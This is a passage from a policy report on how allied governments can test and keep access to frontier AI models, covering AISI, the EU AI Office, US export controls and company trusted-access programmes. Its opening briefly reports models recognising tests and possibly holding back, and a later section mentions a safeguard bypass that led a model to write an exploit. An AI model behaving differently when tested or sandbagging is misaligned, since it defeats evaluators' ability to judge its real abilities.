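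Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, relays OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. A successful attack is good evidence of ability because a model cannot fake one. A failure is weaker evidence because the model might have held back, and good behaviour during a test is weaker still.

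Neither AISI nor CAISI can stop a release under its voluntary agreements. If AISI found a serious danger a week before launch, it could tell the company, ministers and the US government, but the company could still release the model.

### A legal right of access

A binding right of access, which the European Union already has, would solve some of these problems. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Article 92 lets the office evaluate a model when the company's documents are not enough to determine whether it complies, or when the office wants to investigate a serious risk across the Union. The office can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

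A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

These powers are much stronger than AISI's, but they mostly begin later. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass a set threshold of computing power. This notice can come before release, but it doesn't give the AI Office time to test the model before launch.

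| Limit | Would a binding right of access cure it? | The EU's position |
|---|---|---|
| The company withholds the model | Mostly, if the company sells in that market and its home government allows access | The Commission can fine a company that refuses |
| The test period is too short | Only if the law sets a minimum period before release | The office can take longer, but usually after release |
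| The tested version differs from the released one | Largely, if the right covers the final version and later changes | The office can examine the version on sale |
| The model recognises tests | No, though deeper technical access may help testers notice | The same |
| Testers cannot stop a release | No, because this needs a separate power | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model already on the market |

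Britain could copy the EU's approach, but a company under legal compulsion might supply only the minimum and send lawyers instead of engineers. AISI is not a regulator, so a company can show it an embarrassing result without handing evidence to the body that might fine it. However, voluntary access is least dependable during a dispute, when an ally may need it most.

A modest legal minimum would deal with much of this. The law could guarantee access to the final version of each major model for a fixed number of weeks, and leave early versions and staff time to voluntary agreement. AISI could do the testing without enforcing the law. But a company could launch later in Britain than elsewhere, and attackers abroad could use the model before the British launch. A country with a small market would have even less leverage.

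### Which allies could use access

Running a test costs much less than building one. AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 in computing, assuming each cost $168, the typical figure for a successful run. Building the range took five months of work, with help from an American security company and the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI also had years of earlier results for comparison.

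An ally would need people who can attack networks, people who can get the best out of a model, and people who know which abilities would matter to a real enemy. It would also need secure computers, because even if the weights stay with the developer, a stolen login to a model without safeguards would be valuable to an attacker, as would records of a successful attack.

Few allies have all of this. The most plausible candidates are the countries with institutes in the international measurement network, such as Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and France. Each could start with a narrow subject it already knows well. The EU's AI Office can fill gaps with outside experts. New Zealand and most smaller European allies would probably gain more by sending a few specialists to work at AISI than by asking each company for their own access.

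Smaller states can rely on AISI's findings for many decisions, since advice to repair flaws faster or disconnect old systems applies almost anywhere. The findings also give them a rough deadline for these changes. According to its website, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The National Cyber Security Centre therefore expects open models with abilities like Astra's to appear during 2027, and attackers could run them without the developer's safeguards. The date is uncertain because AISI has cautioned that its comparison does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

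AISI's findings are less useful for questions specific to one country. A British tester has little reason to check whether a model's safeguards hold in Estonian, or whether the model can attack an unusual system that runs another country's ports. Smaller states also normally have to wait until AISI's findings are published. A private summary from AISI before release would help them more than the full technical paper afterwards, if it included which version of the model AISI had tested. But if a company stopped giving AISI its models, every state that relied on those summaries would lose them at the same time.

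## When can the home government stop a company from sharing?

A developer's home government can forbid it from sharing a model with an allied institute, even if the developer wants to continue. In 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to American models through a legal order in June and, according to press reports, through a request in September. Anthropic obeyed the order within hours and appears to have followed the request too.

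### How export controls apply to information

The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces under a 2018 law. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the "technology" they cover includes information needed to develop or use an item the rules already control, such as software for cyberattacks.

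Officials usually control an item by classifying it, which means giving it a number on a public list that helps determine which exports need a licence. In June 2026 the list had no entry for model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had created one, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which it argued would have held back American innovation.

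Commerce can also bypass the list by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Because the letters are private, an ally may first learn of one when a model it uses stops working.

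Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A British official visiting a developer's office in San Francisco is therefore in much the same legal position as a colleague in London.

Secrecy law restricts sharing separately from export law. If an American agency gives a developer a classified assessment of its model, the developer needs the government's permission to pass the assessment to an ally, even if the developer's own tests found much the same thing.

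Officials can also ask a developer not to share. The developer has no legal duty to comply, but it may worry that refusing will lose it government business or lead to a binding letter.

### Weights, hosted use and briefings

Model weights are the clearest case for export control, because anyone who receives them has the technology itself. But a control on weights alone would not stop an ally from testing a model through an interface, since the weights stay on the developer's servers. Rozenshtein notes that such a control would mainly affect the developer's own foreign employees, who may include the people best able to fix whatever worries the government.

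It is much less clear whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the case that it does not. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights or source code. In 2016 the export bureau said potential access to technology is not a release of it, and the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

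The government's best reply is that a model can be distilled, meaning that another model can be trained on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have copied its models' abilities this way. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this reply is unconvincing, because source code can also be reconstructed from object code, and the rules still exempt object code.

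In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless makes a broader case for the government, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. That is a good reason for the law to cover hosted models, but it does not show that current law does. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that lawmakers thought the existing rules were inadequate.

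The government could instead try to control particular answers. If a model writes a working attack, that text might count as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and the user has clearly received it. This argument would cover some of what AISI's testers produce, but it would not justify banning every use of the model.

The regulations treat telling a foreign person about controlled technology as a release, so the content of a briefing matters more than whether it is spoken or written. A developer that tells a ministry its model completed a simulated attack in six of ten attempts probably reveals nothing that would help anyone build a controlled item. Explaining how the attack worked, or how the company trained the model, is riskier. The regulations exempt widely available material, so a developer can normally repeat to an ally what it has already published.

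| What the ally receives | Is it an export? | What this means for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very probably | It needs a licence once Commerce imposes a control |
| Use of a hosted model | Disputed | It may have to obey an order that a court might later reject |
| A working attack written by the model | Possibly | It should take legal advice before sharing |
| A summary of test results | Probably not | It can usually share, unless the summary includes classified material |
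| An American agency's classified assessment | Secrecy law matters more | It needs the government's permission |

These are readings of unsettled law, and a cautious company lawyer may advise against sharing even a summary.

### The executive order of 2 June

The US government first tried a voluntary approach. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

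The agencies also had to design a scheme under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

The order does not mention allied governments. If AISI counts as one of the other trusted partners, it may have to wait until the US agencies' period ends. If a developer finishes a model 40 days before launch and US agencies use their full 30 days first, AISI gets ten days, little more than half the time SecureBio had to test GPT-6.2 Astra.

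The threshold is classified, so developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet it, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out. Allies can't know either unless the US government tells them, so they can't predict which models will reach their testers late.

Lawyers also doubted that the scheme would stay fully voluntary. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the scheme has no penalties, but that a developer who stays out may find it harder to win government contracts or be selected as a trusted partner. Ropes & Gray adds that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become the expected standard.

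### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for cyber defence, through Anthropic's trusted-access programme, Project Glasswing.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

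On 16 June a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI used that access to look for risks, but the access did not protect British users from the shutdown.

#### The legal authority

The US government did not publish the letter. Early commentators, including Rozenshtein and Just Security, had to infer its probable legal basis from Anthropic's description. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, so the authority Commerce invoked is now public.

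Commerce cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), lets an agency set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets Commerce require licences when an export might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Commerce had never used the first provision against a commercially available AI model.

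The second provision is an odd basis for a worldwide restriction. Britain and Canada are close intelligence partners of the United States, yet the letter treated their citizens like Russian citizens. It did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It was also unclear whether using a hosted model counted as an export, and the Harvard Law Review essay calls the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

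Plaintiffs argued in a lawsuit filed on 23 June that the law does not let Commerce treat hosted access as a release of technology. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts had little time to consider the point. Sanctions law, the main alternative, might have been an even weaker legal basis for the controls, because Congress has barred its use against "informational materials".

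Anthropic complied before any court could review the order, and a company that faces criminal and civil penalties will usually do the same. So an ally can't rely on a developer to maintain the ally's access just because the home government's legal case is weak.

#### The dispute over the facts

The two sides described the danger very differently. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable 5's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon usable. He said officials imposed the controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

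Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It argued that one narrow bypass was no reason to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying this standard to every company would essentially stop all new releases.

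According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found the bypass, which led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code exploiting one of them. Anthropic reported that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit.

On the public evidence, Anthropic's account of the bypass is stronger. Anthropic named the models it used for comparison, and other researchers can use many of them. More than 80 cyber-security executives and experts also asked Lutnick to lift the controls. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and outsiders can't easily check whether it had refused an earlier request to fix the flaw.

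Anthropic did not deny that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but it wanted that power to come from a law with a transparent process "grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein similarly argues that Congress should set the standards if the government is going to switch models on and off. The R Street Institute, a think tank, objects to all export controls on software because enforcement works best for physical goods that inspectors can track by serial number.

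#### How the controls ended

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 27 June, citing one unnamed person, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and the government were also working on a policy for future disputes. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

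By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often, so part of what the company gave up for the settlement was the quality of its product.

When the controls ended, only the approved US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for Glasswing's other domestic and international partners, so foreign partners could still be waiting for US agreement after the legal restriction had ended.

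In new commitments, Anthropic also promised the US government early access to important models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work with the government and other companies on a shared security standard. It hoped this could become a template for global coordination, but the commitments did not include the same treatment for allied governments.

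### Restrictions by agreement

In the same month, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview, following White House concerns reported by Combs. Rozenshtein wrote in mid-June that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar export controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. OpenAI therefore seems to have accepted the limits without a directive, soon after seeing what could happen to a company in dispute with the government.

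By July, officials may also have been choosing customers. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report in which two unnamed people said the administration now decided which organisations could join Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. The White House said that participation was voluntary. Both accounts could be true if a developer can stay out of the scheme but has to accept the government's choices once it joins.

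The framework required by the June order was due by 1 August, but the government has not published it. Allies therefore can't check whether their institutes count as trusted partners, or what a developer should do if the American review takes longer than 30 days.

### The dispute over AISI

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received it beforehand. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the FT described this as the first time a company had withheld a major model from AISI before launch. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist to suit the Trump administration. Around that time, however, Anthropic gave the older Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cyber-security agency.

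AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the lack of access in a September letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes de Zoete as writing that Anthropic had "made clear" that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that AISI spoke daily with companies including Anthropic.

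Mint quotes de Zoete's claim that AISI's relationships let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". The claim was fair, since AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, but Britain could not learn what Mythos 5.1 could do by testing a rival's model.

Anthropic gave no reason, but at launch it said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. This suggests that the summer arrangement was still in force and that foreign partners were waiting for American agreement.

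Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, when it reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test new models first. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the story, attributes Politico's report to two unnamed sources, one of them a senior administration official.

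The next day a British official, also unnamed, confirmed the story to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Both companies declined to comment, and the White House did not reply. Politico inferred that Anthropic had complied with the request, but the published accounts do not establish that officials made the request before 1 September.

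The request had no obvious legal force, since the June order ruled out mandatory clearance. Anthropic still had good reason to cooperate. The Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk in February, and Anthropic was still challenging that decision in court in June. Commerce had also shut down Anthropic's best models in one evening. Anthropic may have thought that refusing the White House over a British test wasn't worth the risk.

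On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. According to Rozen, spokespeople for Trump and both companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

Narayan, the AI minister, said on the record the following day that conversations with the US government had made him confident AISI could test the latest models. The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The only model Narayan named was Google's, while the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic.

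AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence of the reversal because it shows that OpenAI was sharing unreleased models again. It remains unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

| Claim | First evidence | Later confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before launch | Financial Times report | De Zoete's letter to Parliament |
| The White House asked both companies to wait for US tests | Two unnamed people, speaking to Politico | An unnamed British official, speaking to Bloomberg |
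| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | Politico's inference | None from Anthropic |
| The White House reversed the request | Telegraph report | Narayan's statement, then AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra |

### Should American agencies test first?

The senior official gave Politico two reasons for the request: the developers are American companies, and the government wants to secure US systems before partners receive the models. The official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

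The second reason has some merit. The June order directs agencies to strengthen federal networks and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. If a new model can find serious flaws in their software, a few weeks' head start lets them repair some before more people have the model. Each extra government with access also adds some risk of a leak.

Giving AISI access lets a small group of vetted testers use the model. Delaying that access does not help an American hospital fix its software. The delay does make a leak from AISI less likely, but this security benefit is probably small once a set of US organisations is already using the model, as with Mythos 5.1.

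The delay can also hurt the United States. Anthropic says that AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, alongside the US government and private groups. American customers benefit when a British tester finds a weakness that everyone else missed, but the tester has to get the model in time to find it.

Allies face the same danger as soon as the model exists, because someone could steal it or a rival could match it. Responding to Politico's report, the British government said these risks "do not stop at national borders". In July the House of Commons science committee had already warned that the UK might not be able to count even on its allies for access (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026).

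The companies objected in June and were mostly silent in September. Anthropic's complaint about vague grounds applies at least as well to an informal request. Commerce's letter cited provisions a court could examine, but the reported request had no published standard or end date. Just Security had warned in June that private, one-off directives leave industry and the public unsure what threat the government is responding to.

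The US government has a reasonable claim to test a model first when it could endanger government systems, but the claim is much weaker if the testing period has no fixed end. Allies would lose less if US agencies had a set number of days to test the model and AISI then had a guaranteed period to test it before customers received it.

The September request, as reported, covered access to models but not conversations about them. So Anthropic could probably have told AISI in general terms what Mythos 5.1 could do while withholding the model itself. The two were talking every day, but neither has said publicly whether Anthropic did so.

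## How can allies secure continued access to models?

An allied government that uses a model to defend its own networks can judge the model directly rather than rely on the company's briefings, because it sees which flaws the model finds in the government's software, how many of its reports are false alarms and how long the repairs take. If access ends, the government loses a defensive tool and also stops learning what attackers with a similar model could do.

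One reason the European Commission gave for welcoming OpenAI's offer of a cyber model in May 2026 was that access would let it "follow deployment of the model very closely, and address security concerns" (Quartz, 2026). The director general of NATO's communications agency said that using OpenAI's models would help the agency learn its own usage patterns and costs and "evaluate competing solutions", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*.

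How much a government learns about a model depends on which version it can use. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced security requests. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of them, while the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 2%, even with the looser safeguards that approved defenders get. A ministry that had used only the general model could badly underestimate how much OpenAI's technology would help an attacker.

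### The company programmes

Anthropic and OpenAI each run a trusted-access programme that gives vetted organisations a model, or a less restricted version of one, that the public can't use. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview. By June they had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

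On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would give about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries access to the model, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies. It chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

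Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a Financial Times report, citing one unnamed person, that listed countries including Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, India, France and Germany. The government of a listed country may have to ask its own power companies whether they are members.

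Allies with no members in Glasswing still benefit from it, because when a member fixes widely used software, everyone who installs the update is safer. But these allies learn very little about the model from the update.

The US government ordered the June suspension ten days after the announcement. When it lifted the controls, Anthropic and the administration continued with Glasswing, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

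OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers specialised cyber models for tasks such as testing whether an attacker could exploit a flaw. Both are open to approved individuals and organisations doing authorised work. OpenAI checks their identity, monitors their use and requires legal attestations.

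By September OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). It also committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, and wanted defenders to use the money within six months. American defenders such as water companies and local banks would come first, and OpenAI intended to include partner countries in the following weeks.

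OpenAI has sought out allied governments. After briefing Five Eyes officials in April, it opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May, announced in its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). George Osborne, the former British chancellor who leads OpenAI's work with governments, then offered the European Commission access and began contacting EU member states. In the same period, Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cyber agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

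By November, NATO was using OpenAI's models to process up to 300 billion tokens a month, counting both input and output. Yeni Şafak also lists ENISA and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland as OpenAI's partners.

Neither company fully controls who joins. In July, Constantin relayed a report that the administration was choosing members for both programmes. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes similar uncertainty about the White House's "trusted partner" programme, which gives companies access to models before public release.

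### What governments have promised

The June suspension came days before the G7 summit in Evian, France. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let non-US countries or companies use advanced American models for cyber defence, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. This account came from unnamed sources, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The leaders did not agree on the scheme, but in their joint statement they pledged closer coordination and asked officials to assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

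The interior and security ministers of the Five Eyes countries met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August and committed to work with industry on shared security priorities, "including enabling timely access to frontier models" (Australian Department of Home Affairs, *Five Country Ministerial 2026*, 2026). But they did not define "timely", name any recipients or explain what would happen if a government blocked access.

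The British government published the *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026) on 28 August. Four days later, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without having given it to AISI. The Commerce Department and the White House had made that year's decisions on foreign access, so the ministers who made the promise were not in charge of the policy.

The ministers also discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny. If the five governments agreed on those characteristics, that could eventually be more useful to allies than the promise of access, because an ally could predict which models Washington was likely to restrict and prepare a replacement.

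Pax Silica is a US-led initiative, launched in 2025, to secure the supply chains behind AI. The EU and several European governments joined in late June 2026, while the White House was still restricting their access to frontier models. On 15 November several members signed the San Francisco Declaration, which sets out the technologies and infrastructure they need to protect from theft and illicit transfer. Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the UK attended, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026).

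As reported, the declaration is about protecting technology and doesn't promise access to models. A member that protects American technology well can argue that it deserves access, but the US government doesn't have to agree. A. J. Bhadelia, of the Canadian developer Cohere, told Axios that governments were joining Pax Silica and working with American suppliers where they could, while planning to "build around what we can't".

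| Arrangement | Who decides | Who qualifies | What can end access | Does it bind anyone to provide a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic, with US government involvement | Organisations that maintain critical software and meet security requirements | Anthropic's decision or a US order | Only as far as each private contract does |
| Daybreak | OpenAI, reportedly with US government involvement | Approved defenders doing authorised work | Breach of the rules, OpenAI's decision or a US order | Only as far as each private contract does |
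| G7 "trusted partners" | Undecided | Countries or companies | It never began | No |
| Five Country promise | Each of the five governments | Unspecified | A change of policy | No, it is a political commitment |
| Pax Silica | The United States and other members | Member governments | It grants no access | No |

Neither company has published its contracts with allied governments. Those contracts may give an ally a claim against the company, but a private contract doesn't bind the US government.

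### Bargaining with Washington

An ally can try to persuade the US government to guarantee access. In return, allies can offer their part in the chip supply chain and AISI's help in finding weaknesses before launch. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that allies should build up such strengths so that the United States also depends on them.

A concession from one administration may not last. The White House's reported request about AISI became public less than a month after the Five Country promise. Washington can also increase its demands. An ally might secure access this year by buying American data centres, and next year Washington might want it to weaken a law. A Commission spokesperson told Axios that European legislation was "not up for negotiation", which limits what the EU can offer.

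But no contract with a company can stop the US government from issuing an order, so an ally that wants protection from such orders eventually has to negotiate with Washington. Bargaining can work. The White House reportedly dropped that request within weeks. Butcher (2026) called this "a big win for the UK" in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. It isn't public whether Britain gave anything in return. Butcher expected a new fight because Britain was preparing to call for international AI regulation.

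A promise of access would last longer if Congress put it into law. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, thinks the administration was wrong to withhold Mythos from Five Eyes partners and that Australia should have priority access to the best American models. Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports that she thinks the administration's position could shift now that Democrats have a majority in Congress. One member's support is far from enough to pass a law, but there is a precedent in the exemption for arms exports to Australia and Britain, which began with an act of Congress.

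### Contracts and data centres

Allies can also give companies more to lose by abandoning them. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that most countries can't build frontier models alone and should import them under national framework agreements with several developers. Each agreement would cover the government's own use and set minimum terms for private firms. He thinks ordinary subscriptions are too unreliable because developers keep changing prices and products, and customers have little room to negotiate.

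Leicht distinguishes three risks, each of which needs its own remedy.

| Risk to the importer | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Worse terms | The supplier raises its price or offers a weaker model | Software that lets users switch between suppliers |
| Reduced supply | The supplier moves scarce computing power to its own research or to American customers | Data centres in several countries, run by different firms |
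| A complete cut-off | The home government orders the supplier to stop | Secure domestic infrastructure for the most sensitive uses, and a less advanced developer in a friendly country as a fallback |

Reduced supply is hard to guard against because countries can't stockpile a hosted model as they do oil. Every answer needs computing power when someone asks. An ally can gain some influence by hosting data centres in return for guaranteed access. Head Topics reports that Australia is one of a handful of countries Anthropic is considering for its second model-training site. If Anthropic trained its models there, an interruption would hurt the company as well as its Australian customers.

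This strategy could fail. A data centre outside Sydney may use American chips, have an American operator, and run a model whose weights belong to an American company. If the US government ordered that company to stop serving Australians, the company would probably obey, as Anthropic did in June, and Australia might be left with a data centre but no model to run in it.

Leicht accepts that importers can't fully escape the risk of a cut-off. Contracts still help protect them against worse terms and reduced supply, which can happen without a confrontation between governments. They also make a cut-off more expensive, because American companies would lose revenue and the use of their foreign computing power. An ally with several suppliers may lose access to only one. The EU, for example, used GPT-5.5-Cyber while still trying to get Mythos. TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns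 to ChatGPT 5.5* inferred from AISI's tests that the OpenAI model might protect European institutions equally well.

That substitute worked because the June order covered only Anthropic's models. In September the White House reportedly made its request to both companies, so having two American suppliers would not have been enough. An ally needs at least one fallback outside the United States, such as the French developer Mistral or an open-weight model on its own computers, even though these are usually less capable.

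### Building shared capacity

If allies can't rely on access that another country controls, they could build a frontier model together. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership of "bridge powers" in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. These are countries with substantial AI talent and computing power, but too little of either to reach the frontier alone. They argue that such countries must otherwise either depend on foreign models or fall behind countries that use them. If a state depends on foreign models, the supplier could also copy its data, limit its service or withhold the best versions.

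The members would share the cost of training, which is the largest fixed cost. They would pool computing power at a few main sites, recruit researchers together and share the cost of preparing data. Each member could contribute money, equipment or staff, and a licence would guarantee its access to the finished model. Abecassis and colleagues cite CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Airbus as partial precedents. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

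Belfield has proposed a US-led public-private partnership in which allies and companies would carry out the largest training runs together. This would avoid a contest with Washington over chips, and allies could take part in decisions about the model from the start. But they would still depend on the United States unless the founding agreement gave them their own copies of the weights or a right to keep using the model after a dispute.

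The best objection to a project without the United States is that it would be expensive and would still need American goods. In an interview with Reed (2026), recorded a week after the June order, Leicht put the cost at about $500 billion over four years, plus $100 billion for every six months of delay. Two years of negotiation would therefore raise the total to about $900 billion. He also estimated that the project would need three million recent Nvidia chips. According to the blueprint, five large European data centres are expected to have at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, which together would be about a sixth of the chips Leicht says are needed.

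Washington could block the sale of those chips and stop the project's engineers from using American coding models. It could also retaliate, for instance by raising tariffs or sharing less intelligence. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in a note that their plan assumes continued access to advanced chips, many of which American companies sell.

Proponents argue that the partnership need not match American spending. They point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier with much less money. They want members to focus on new methods and reliability. Building even a model behind the frontier would improve the members' bargaining position and leave them with data centres and trained staff. Members would also still have their own model if they were cut off from foreign ones.

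This reply is convincing for a good fallback model but much less convincing for a project meant to reach the frontier. The United States had nearly 14 times as much AI computing power as the rest of the G7 combined in October 2025, by the blueprint's own count. Leicht thinks a large group of allies could afford the full project, but that it probably won't happen because no treasury would pay for it. He still told Reed that a country wanting certainty would need its own frontier model, since every cheaper strategy is a bet that the country won't need one.

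For the next few years, most allies would do better to sign contracts with several developers, use their bargaining power to get lasting legal permission from Washington, and jointly fund a less advanced fallback that would work even if the negotiations failed.

### What a continuity commitment would say

A continuity commitment is a promise not to end access to a model without notice, a transition period or a substitute. Governments could put one in their contracts with developers. The periods in this table are illustrative.

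| Term | What the company would promise | What would remain under an order with immediate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 90 days before it retires a model or ends a contract, and a call to a named official within an hour of any forced stop | The call |
| Grounds for suspension | To suspend access only for a legal order, misuse by that customer or a serious fault in the model, and to state which applies | The explanation, unless secrecy law prevents it |
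| Transition | 30 days of limited use for urgent repairs, with copies of all the customer's results | Results the customer has already copied |
| Substitute | A named replacement, which the customer has already tested on its own systems | The replacement, if the order doesn't cover it |
| Government users | Separate, verified accounts that are the last to lose access and the first to regain it | Faster restoration, or uninterrupted access if the order exempts allied governments |

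Suppose an allied cyber agency is using a model to check hospital software. The agency has found 400 flaws and repaired 150 when the developer's home government orders the developer to cut off foreign users that evening. The notice and transition periods are now useless, because continuing the service would be illegal. If the agency's results exist only in the developer's system, it may also lose the list of the 250 flaws still to repair. If it has copied the results every day and tested a replacement model, it can continue the repairs the next morning, though it may find new flaws more slowly.

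The company can prepare the most useful parts of this before any order arrives. It could help government users install an open-weight model and give them a weaker model from its own range. In June, for example, Anthropic's older models remained lawful substitutes. It could also promise its allied government users that it will apply for a licence for them on the day of an order, which would at least give officials a specific request to answer.

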